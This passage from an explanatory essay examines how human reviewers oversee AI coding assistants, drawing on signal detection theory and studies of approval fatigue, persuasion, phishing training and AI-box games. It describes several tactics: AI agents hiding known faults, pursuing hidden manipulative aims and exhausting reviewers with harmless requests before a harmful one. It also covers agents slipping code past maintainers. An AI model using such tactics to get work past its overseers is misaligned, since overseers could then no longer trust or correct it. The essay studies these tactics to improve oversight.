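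The bank may therefore be most at risk when somebody suggests that an assistant with forty good changes no longer needs a full review, or can approve small changes itself, rather than during the engineer's forty-first review. The suggestion would seem sensible given the assistant's record, and it might be. Requiring a second approval or rotating reviewers would at least bring in someone who hasn't spent six weeks getting on well with the assistant.

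Outsiders were decisive in both software cases. Freund was investigating slow logins and had no working relationship with Jia Tan to protect. Demir didn't know the person he thought he was accusing. Both examined what the software did, so they could reach a conclusion without judging anybody's character. When Demir began to doubt himself, he settled the matter by running the code, which more discussion with the two accounts could not have done.

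Nothing technical limits an AI to short-term pressure. In February 2026, an agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account and submitted 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026). Its code was good enough that maintainers of widely used projects accepted several changes without knowing that an AI had written them. The agent then began sending maintainers unsolicited emails.

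TechNadu doesn't report that any of this code was malicious, and having a few changes accepted is far from controlling a project. But Jia Tan spent 17 months earning trust in XZ Utils, while an agent can start building a record in dozens of projects at once. The effort needed to earn trust has helped protect gatekeepers, and agents greatly reduce how much of it an attacker has to put in.

None of these cases shows whether social cues work on an overseer who knows they come from a machine. Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, the maintainers who accepted Kai Gritun's code didn't know what had written it, and the participants in the scam study believed they were texting two people. The engineer knows her assistant is an AI, but that knowledge would help her less if the assistant could also write to her as a customer, a colleague or a second reviewer. Controlling which accounts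 it can use is therefore as important as the tone of its messages.

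## How does trust in a system change what a reviewer lets through?

Even if the bank controls every account its assistant can write from, the engineer still has to decide how much evidence of a fault is enough to reject a change. She rarely has proof, because sound code can also have an oddly long function or seem to be missing a test. Her approval rate depends on both how well she can tell faulty work from sound work and how much evidence she wants before she rejects anything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

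### A threshold for rejecting work

Suppose the engineer's suspicion of each change can be measured on a scale. For sound changes, her suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty changes, the curve has the same spread but is centred on 2. The distance between the centres is her sensitivity. She rejects a change when her suspicion exceeds her approval threshold.

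With a threshold of 1, halfway between the centres, she approves 15.9 percent of faulty work and rejects 15.9 percent of sound work. The table shows what happens if goodwill towards the assistant raises her threshold, or if she pays less attention.

| The engineer's state | Sensitivity | Threshold | Faulty work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
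| Goodwill raises her threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| She pays less attention | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| She pays less attention and gets stricter to compensate | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Her colleagues would probably welcome the effect of goodwill, because she sends back fewer sound changes and seems easier to deal with. If one change in ten is faulty, her approval rate rises from 77 to 87 percent. But faulty changes also rise from 2.1 to 3.5 percent of those she approves, and the bank may not find the faults for months.

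Skimming, by contrast, makes faulty code look more like sound code, so the two curves move closer together. If the reviewer keeps her old threshold, she lets through half the faults while rejecting as much sound work as before. If she gets stricter to compensate, she approves the same 30.9 percent of faulty work as a reviewer swayed by goodwill, but rejects nearly a third of the sound work. Researchers who count only missed faults can't tell these two reviewers apart, so they must also count needless rejections.

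A reviewer who trusts the assistant may want more evidence before rejecting its work and may also read less of it.

### When a higher threshold is right

Raising the threshold isn't always a mistake. The best threshold depends on how common faults are, what each kind of error costs and how sensitive the reviewer is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for people working with automated warnings. Let *r* be the number of sound changes for every faulty one, and *k* the cost of approving a faulty change divided by the cost of rejecting a sound one. For the engineer at her original sensitivity,

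best threshold = 1 + ½ ln(*r*/*k*).

If one change in ten is faulty, *r* is 9. If approving a fault is nine times as bad as a needless rejection, *k* is also 9 and the best threshold is 1. If the assistant then improves until only one change in 25 is faulty, the best threshold rises to about 1.5. At that threshold the reviewer approves a larger share of the faults, but because there are fewer faults, only 1.2 get through in every hundred changes, compared with 1.6 before.

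So raising her threshold from 1 to 1.5 is right if the assistant's work has improved and wrong if she did it because of the assistant's compliments. The bank can't tell which by watching her. It needs to know how many of the assistant's changes are faulty, and whether today's change is like the ones behind its good record. A fault in login code may do far more harm than nine needless rejections. If it does a hundred times as much harm as one needless rejection, and one change in ten is faulty, the best threshold is about −0.2. At that threshold, she would send back more than half of the sound changes.

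In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, not by how often people intervene. In the most demanding form they describe, people step in when the AI is wrong and rely on it when it works well, so an overseer who never trusts it also fails. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures trust by how far people move their threshold in response to a system's output; the further they move it, the more they trust the system. This measure doesn't need questionnaires, whose answers often didn't match what people did in the experiments on bribes, games and advice.

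### What people let agents do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, counted both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

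Volunteers saw one of four kinds of approval request. The last two columns of the table come from applying the signal detection model to the study's totals. "Lean towards approval" is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two curves. The engineer's lean was therefore 0 at the start and 0.5 after goodwill raised her threshold.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity | Lean towards approval |
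|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers who saw only a short description leaned more towards approval than the engineer did when influenced by goodwill, although they had no history with the agent and it had done nothing to please them. With more evidence, reviewers told the requests apart better and leaned less towards approval. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

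The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests were unsafe, far more than you would expect in ordinary work. Leaning strongly towards approval may be sensible when nearly every request is harmless.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar tendency among people outside the software industry. In the study, 113 Americans supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94 percent of the necessary ones and 40 percent of the excessive ones.

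Another group first set their own rules for when the assistant could act, had to ask first, or could never act. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions it asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this and didn't randomly assign everyone in this group. Some approvals may have been deliberate. Among people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People felt about equally in control whichever system they used.

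The largest figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it.

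Anthropic published this result to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, should replace most of the requests. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check needlessly rejected commands in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the testers had poor sensitivity or a very high threshold for rejecting a command. Still, the testers caught fewer than one in seven, so the catch rate could be much higher under other conditions and still be low.

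Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it can't show how often people who switch off approval requests come to harm.

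More involvement doesn't necessarily make reviewers better at stopping an agent's problematic actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. When people worked from a plan, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping one once it was visible. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

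### How approval changes with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on code maintainers. It covers 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents wrote for public software projects, made by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

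Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much work, or they may have become so used to approving that they stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in the number of comments they wrote. But a reviewer who finds less to object to will also write fewer comments, so this pattern fits justified trust nearly as well.

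In the signal detection model, approval rates can rise because reviewers' threshold for flagging a fault has gone up or because there are fewer faults. All the agents received updates during the seven-month study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that better agents don't fully explain the rise. While 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so.

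In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the faults so that in two of the tasks, the agent's code was faulty but passed the automatic checks. They had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a fault and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it. So the engineer's confidence in a change would be a poor guide to whether she had checked it well, but the time she spent might be a better one.

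The experiment also suggests how quickly a good result makes people less careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after the agent visibly failed a task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. The result needs repeating, because the second figure comes from just six people and participants overall caught about as many hidden faults before a visible failure as after one. But it matches what people said in interviews before the experiment. One regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

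### Approval without affection

Fatigue is enough to make reviewers approve too much, even if they don't like the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's experiment, testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those after 50 or more requests. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which could explain some of the drop. The requests were for permission to run commands, which left little room for praise or favours.

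A heavier workload could also make reviewers more lenient, but it is unlikely to explain the data from public projects on its own. The typical wait for a review in those projects did rise, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But an overloaded reviewer should become more lenient with everyone, and Yu and colleagues found that approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects between January and June 2025, from about 38 to 29 percent, while approval of agents' changes rose.

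Reviewers also scrutinize a system less when it has a good track record, often for sound reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. One complained that following an agent's reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

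Automation bias is harder to justify, and it often takes the form of a shortcut. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, some of them treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is trust in a procedure more than in a partner, since an engineer could take the same shortcut with an assistant she disliked.

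One of Anthropic's figures is evidence against the idea that users approve an agent's requests out of general goodwill toward it. Users who approve 97 percent of requests to run commands reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. If they approved commands because they liked the system, they should be lenient about its plans too. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different one, but they suggest that people examine an agent's work when the decision seems worth their time.

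Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent practise the skill less, so they become worse at judging its output. If developers train the agent on tired reviewers' approvals, it may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that such reviewers approve.

Their case for long-term damage to overseers is weaker than their case for fatigue. Some of the evidence they cite is about other activities, such as writing essays with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden faults than people with less. The experiment had a small sample and a single session, but it measured the relevant ability directly.

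### Overseers as a target

A system or an attacker could exploit these weaknesses without charming the reviewer. For example, an agent could ask for fifty harmless permissions before asking for a harmful one, or make sure its code passes the tests the reviewer relies on.

Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examine oversight as a security team would examine software. They map what passes between the AI, its users, the overseers, the overseers' software and their managers, and look for places where somebody could interfere. An overseer reduces some risks but also gives attackers a new target, since they might deceive, threaten or bribe her, or tamper with the information she relies on. The attacker in this analysis is usually a person or a government, but could also be a powerful, compromised AI agent that tries to evade oversight. Ditz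 and colleagues identify possible attacks but don't estimate how often they would succeed.

### Same work, different manner

To isolate the effect of social cues, researchers would have to change only the assistant's manner. They could adapt Wen and colleagues' experiment for professional maintainers, giving two groups identical code changes, technical explanations and records of past work. One group's assistant would also thank the maintainers, praise their comments and mention help it had given. The other group's assistant would send neutral messages of equal length, so that they took the same time to read.

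If the friendly assistant's reviewers approved more faulty code and rejected sound code less often, its manner would probably have made them want stronger evidence of a fault before rejecting code. If they approved more faulty code but rejected sound code no less often, they were probably checking less carefully. The experiment would have to run for several weeks for rapport to build.

No study appears to have tested whether an assistant's manner affects people's approval of its work. Li et al. and Yazan et al. both varied an assistant's manner, but neither measured approval.

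*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) is the closest study of thresholds. Its 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. The rest had the same AI output, which was right 70 percent of the time, presented in different ways. In some versions the AI recommended an answer, while in another it only helped people explore the evidence.

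Overall accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ reliably between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. The way a system presents its work can therefore change a reviewer's threshold while accuracy stays the same, and measuring only accuracy would miss the change. None of the versions was warmer than another, so the result doesn't show that friendliness has this effect.

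A proper test would also need to be large. To detect a rise from 15.9 to 30.9 percent of faulty work approved, researchers would need about 120 decisions on faulty changes in each group, and more if each person made several. Hossain and colleagues had 120 for each kind of request. If friendliness raised the threshold only from 1 to 1.1, reviewers would approve 18.4 percent of faulty work, and researchers would need about 3,400 decisions per group to detect the difference. Even with an effect that small, the bank's 500 reviewers would approve another 25 of every thousand faulty changes.

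## Do expertise, warnings and training protect an overseer?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the bank can't know how much its assistant's manner sways its reviewers. It could still try choosing experienced reviewers, warning them about the assistant, or training them to resist it. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly against human liars, political chatbots and fraudulent emails.

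### Professional lie-catchers

People are poor at telling whether somebody is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special equipment or training. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies.

Police officers, auditors, job interviewers and others whose work exposes them to lies were no more accurate at detecting lies than ordinary people in 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same messages. Across the wider set of studies, the professionals believed people slightly less often (52 percent of the time, compared with 56), but they were no better at picking out liars once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

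Judges were also more inclined to believe people they had seen before, and people in a conversation believed their partner more than outsiders did. Both findings are relevant to an engineer who has worked with the same AI assistant for six weeks.

In signal detection terms, the judges' average sensitivity was 0.24, compared with 2 for the engineer in the earlier example. Suppose she judged each change only by how honest the assistant's messages sounded, with the same sensitivity as these judges. With a threshold halfway between the two curves, she would approve 45 percent of the faulty changes and reject 45 percent of the sound ones.

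The psychologist Timothy Levine thinks that even 54 percent overstates how well people detect lies. According to his truth-default theory, set out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), people believe what they hear unless something makes them consider deception. In laboratory studies, the researcher prompts them to consider it by asking whether someone is lying. Without a prompt, people detect almost no lies. For instance, psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

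Believing people by default is sensible when most of them are honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists some triggers that can interrupt this default, including a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. An overseer's job is also a kind of trigger, since the bank pays the engineer to doubt the code. But she is looking for mistakes, and may never ask whether the assistant is being selective about what it tells her.

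Making an overseer generally suspicious would not make her much better at telling lies from true statements. In Levine's experiments, people who had been put on their guard caught more lies but also disbelieved more true statements, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Experts detect deception much better when they can investigate. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert questioned 33 people and judged every one correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating 97.8 percent of the time. Students who only watched a sample of those 89 interviews were right 93.6 percent of the time, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the questions.

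Six experts are a small sample, and an AI may not give itself away under questioning as a person does. Questioning it also prolongs the conversation, which gives a persuasive system more chances to persuade. The engineer can judge its answers more reliably by checking them against something it doesn't control. Levine argues that outside the laboratory people detect lies mainly by comparing statements with facts and considering motives. The student who caught Mythos 5's malicious change made a similar check when he ran the code. So an overseer's knowledge of the work will probably protect her more than skill at reading character.

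### Does it help to know about AI?

Lemoine's expertise didn't protect him, but there seems to be no experiment on whether people who build or test AI systems for a living are harder for those systems to persuade.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary people with different levels of AI knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people in the United States interact with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel. People who rated their own AI expertise more highly weren't reliably harder to persuade. Each one-step increase in self-rated expertise was associated with 10 percent lower odds of giving in, but the interval runs from 33 percent lower to 20 percent higher. Few of these online participants can have been specialists, so the result is weak evidence about engineers,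 but it does suggest that feeling knowledgeable about AI isn't much protection.

### Knowing the source and knowing the motive

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and two bills in the US Congress proposed similar requirements in 2023. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label makes people harder to persuade. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

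The messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, and the interval rules out a difference much above two points. This result held regardless of people's experience with AI or knowledge of the policy.

Other studies have found that AI labels do affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, a label lowered people's opinion of the adviser's competence but not their willingness to use the advice. The studies may disagree partly because some asked people how persuasive a message seemed instead of measuring whether they changed their minds. The disagreement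 hardly matters for an overseer, because she already knows that an AI wrote the messages.

Warnings about motive have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which an AI argued against participants' political views. Some participants first read a short warning that such systems can have motives besides accuracy, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent.

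That percentage depends on how the results are averaged, because the AI moved people much more on some topics than on others. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter. Telling people which side the AI would argue added no detectable protection. Their general trust in AI didn't reliably fall.

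Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, showed warnings throughout the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an AI that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some saw on-screen warnings that identified the manipulative tactics in the AI's replies, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and explained what hidden aim they might serve. These participants' beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the AI's objective.

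Few people would have worked this out alone. Sabour and colleagues tested agents with hidden aims, and 79 to 87 percent of people in the financial situations still described the agent as helpful. One person who tried an early version of Smith and colleagues' display said it gave them a name for a feeling of being pushed.

A warning that an AI assistant may leave things out to win approval gives an engineer a reason to look for what is missing, which the label "Written by an AI" does not. Suppose one change in ten has a fault that the assistant knows about, and the assistant writes that it knows of no problems. If it always reports the faults it knows about, the engineer can rule those faults out. If it always hides them to win approval, the chance of such a fault is still one in ten. She can't tell from the label which kind of assistant she has.

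But these experiments gave people a warning for one conversation with a system that was trying to mislead or persuade them. They don't show how people would treat an honest system that carried the same warning. A reviewer who distrusted everything would reject a lot of sound code. An engineer who sees the same notice above every change may also stop reading it. In an early trial of the display, people rarely used a detailed side panel because it held too much information.

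The bank also couldn't truthfully say whether its assistant had a hidden aim, or what that aim was. It is encouraging here that a general warning worked about as well as a specific one, although the experiment that compared them was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The gift experiment in Munich also showed that knowing the motive doesn't prevent every social response.

### Eight months of fake phishing emails

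Companies have spent years training staff to resist phishing, a kind of social engineering in which an email tricks its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page of advice.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Each employee received about one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people who clicked to one of four kinds of training page or to an error message with no training.

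Staff in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The kind of email mattered far more, as these four examples show:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

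Training cut clicks on the login email by about two thirds, but few people fell for that email anyway. It barely reduced clicks on the vacation email, which fooled nearly a third of people. How recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course had no link to how often they clicked.

Slightly lowering the chance that each attempt succeeds gives little protection against repeated attempts. If each email fools 10 percent of people, and the attempts are independent, 57 percent will click at least once in eight tries. Lowering the rate to 8.3 percent reduces that to 50 percent. In the trial, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

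Over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who got one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful people, though finishing a static page brought no similar benefit.

Earlier trials found even less benefit from training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people in the trained group clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. Lain (2024) found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that any benefit came from the regular reminder that phishing exists, because employees seldom read the training material.

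What the training says may also matter. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. They estimate that clicking on one fake email and seeing the page that followed made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. But the increase largely disappeared after pages that explained how the email had worked on people's emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged them to report suspicious messages. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking without consequences can make people bolder.

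These trials studied employees doing their ordinary jobs, so they are better evidence about workplaces than most research on persuasion by AI. But for the hospital's staff, spotting fraud was a distraction from treating patients or running an office. Checking code is the engineer's job, so she might pay more attention to a lesson about it. Fake emails also come from strangers, and none of these trials tested whether training helps against a partner that has been useful for weeks.

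### Practising on a weakened version

Inoculation takes its name from vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts that in 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people who meet a weakened argument against their beliefs develop defences against stronger arguments. Researchers have since applied the idea to manipulative tactics. One project ran 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and emotional language as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million people saw.

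Inoculation has produced better results than phishing training. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation increased people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell reliable from unreliable information, without making them distrust everything. General suspicion did not increase sensitivity in the research on lying.

People who learn to recognise a tactic don't always judge better, however. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped them spot emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. An engineer who learns to notice flattery could discount an AI's compliment and still miss a fault in its work. Maertens and colleagues found in 2021 that the protection also fades, lasting about a month after written and video lessons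 and less after games.

Nearly all this evidence concerns headlines, posts and videos, which can't adapt to the reader. Fan and colleagues tested a lesson that is the closest thing to inoculation against a chatbot. Participants acted as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies a reward model would score highest. They also wrote persuasive messages and saw how models use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

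People who took the lesson had 42 percent lower odds of giving in to the next chatbot they talked to. If half would otherwise have given in, that would lower the share to about 37 percent. Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more on average to the charity ($72, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43, compared with $61). This may reflect better judgement rather than just more caution, but the groups were small.

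The main result only just reached statistical significance, and the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. The persuasion also came straight after the lesson. A useful next trial would give professional reviewers practice with faulty changes accompanied by compliments, then test them on real work a few months later.

### The AI-box games

People often cite a series of games as proof that no gatekeeper could hold out against a clever AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took the role of an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer took the role of the gatekeeper who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper could win by continuing to refuse. His first two opponents had both said that an AI couldn't persuade them, and both let him out.

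He kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded them. In 2008 he wrote that he had since played three more games for larger stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped. In 2013 a member of the online forum LessWrong, writing as Tuxedage, reported winning some further games and losing others. There seems to be no controlled replication with randomly chosen gatekeepers and published transcripts.

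If the reports are accurate, a person who expects persuasion and starts out determined to refuse can still give in to text alone, so forewarning does not always work. This fits the experiments on motive, in which warnings weakened persuasion without stopping it.

We can't estimate from the games how often real gatekeepers would give way. Even if the players had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But the players were interested enough in the question to volunteer, and releasing a pretend AI harmed nobody. Without transcripts, we can't tell whether Yudkowsky used sympathy, a good argument or something about the game itself. His opponents had to keep talking to him, whereas the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code could reject it and move on.

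### What one alert reviewer can contribute

An alert reviewer can protect her own decisions and also help the bank by reporting what she noticed. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, people clicked on 12.5 percent of the fake emails and reported 5.6 percent. If 20 people received the same email and responded independently at those rates, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one of them reported it and a 93 percent chance that at least one clicked on it.

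The bank's 500 reviewers are in a similar position if a single approval is enough to release a change. Better training and a well-timed warning would make each reviewer less likely to give in and make it more likely that someone reports a problem. The warning would be most useful before an unusual request, such as one to skip a test or approve a change without the usual review, because it is then more likely to interrupt the habit of believing.

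But the bank shouldn't assume that a reviewer will resist every time. In an experiment where the researchers knew the AI's hidden aim because they had set it, even the strongest warning left about a fifth of the AI's influence in place. A system can also try again with the same reviewer on a worse day, or with another who is easier to persuade.

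## Can the way a system communicates with its reviewer be made safer?

Since no reviewer will resist every time, the bank could also limit what its assistant can say to her. A system's review channel is everything through which its words reach the person who judges its work. At the bank, that includes the chat window, the description attached to each change and the comments in the code. The bank could remove warm language from these messages, hide who wrote them, adjust reviewers' ratings for the effect of style, or have the engineer judge the code before she reads the assistant's case for it. Each measure has a drawback, and some would remove information that could have helped her find a fault.

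### Taking out the warmth

The simplest measure is to stop the assistant from expressing feelings, praising the engineer or making small talk. The bank could instruct it to stop, or have a second model rewrite every message before she sees it. Such rewriting is practical. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of their paper on warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the warmth from a set of replies while keeping the information, and checked a sample by hand.

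Making a system less humanlike may not change what reviewers approve. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. All of them knew it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a first name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed empathy. The least humanlike one had a robot icon and kept to the facts. In a trust game played for real money, people entrusted almost exactly the same amount to each of these two versions. They engaged more with the humanlike version but didn't think it was more competent.

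Results in some countries differed from the average. Humanlike design raised reported trust among Brazilian participants, while one humanlike version lowered it among Japanese participants. These results are tentative because only about 100 people per country used each version.

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether friendly greetings make people rely more on an AI. Fifty people played a trivia game in which an AI's messages gave its confidence in an answer but not the answer itself, and they chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. One AI began half its messages with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of its warmth by 33 percent, but people relied on it only 1.7 percent more.

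Other results are mixed. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), which covered more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people, found that a model's warmth affected how much people trusted it and how useful they found it. The study relied on ratings, but that doesn't explain why it disagrees with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who found no overall rise in trust even in their questionnaire. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots claimed to have a relationship with them. If so, removing such claims could make a system more trusted. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, greetings, praise and emojis didn't make the assistant more persuasive than the plain version.

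Removing warmth is therefore easy but probably achieves little on its own. It also doesn't change how readily the assistant agrees, and in the quarrel experiments agreement swayed people when a chatty style did not. A rewriting model that deletes "Great catch!" can't determine whether the assistant was right to accept the engineer's correction.

Banning every first-person sentence would delete ones such as "I did not test expired passwords", which may be the most useful thing in the message. A blunt system may also annoy people into ignoring good advice. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), a chatbot corrected 158 people's plans in imaginary situations, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. Participants rated the polite messages 3.4 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the blunt ones 2.6, and the blunt ones made them angrier. The bank should aim for plain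 messages that don't give orders.

### Judging the work without its author's voice

A stricter measure is to replace the assistant's free-form message with a form. The bank, not the assistant, writes the questions: what the change does, which tests ran, what happens when a password expires, and what nobody has tested. If the assistant leaves out something important, the engineer sees either a blank or a false statement that can be checked. A length limit would also help, since the AI that out-argued champion debaters lost its advantage when researchers limited it to human speed and length.

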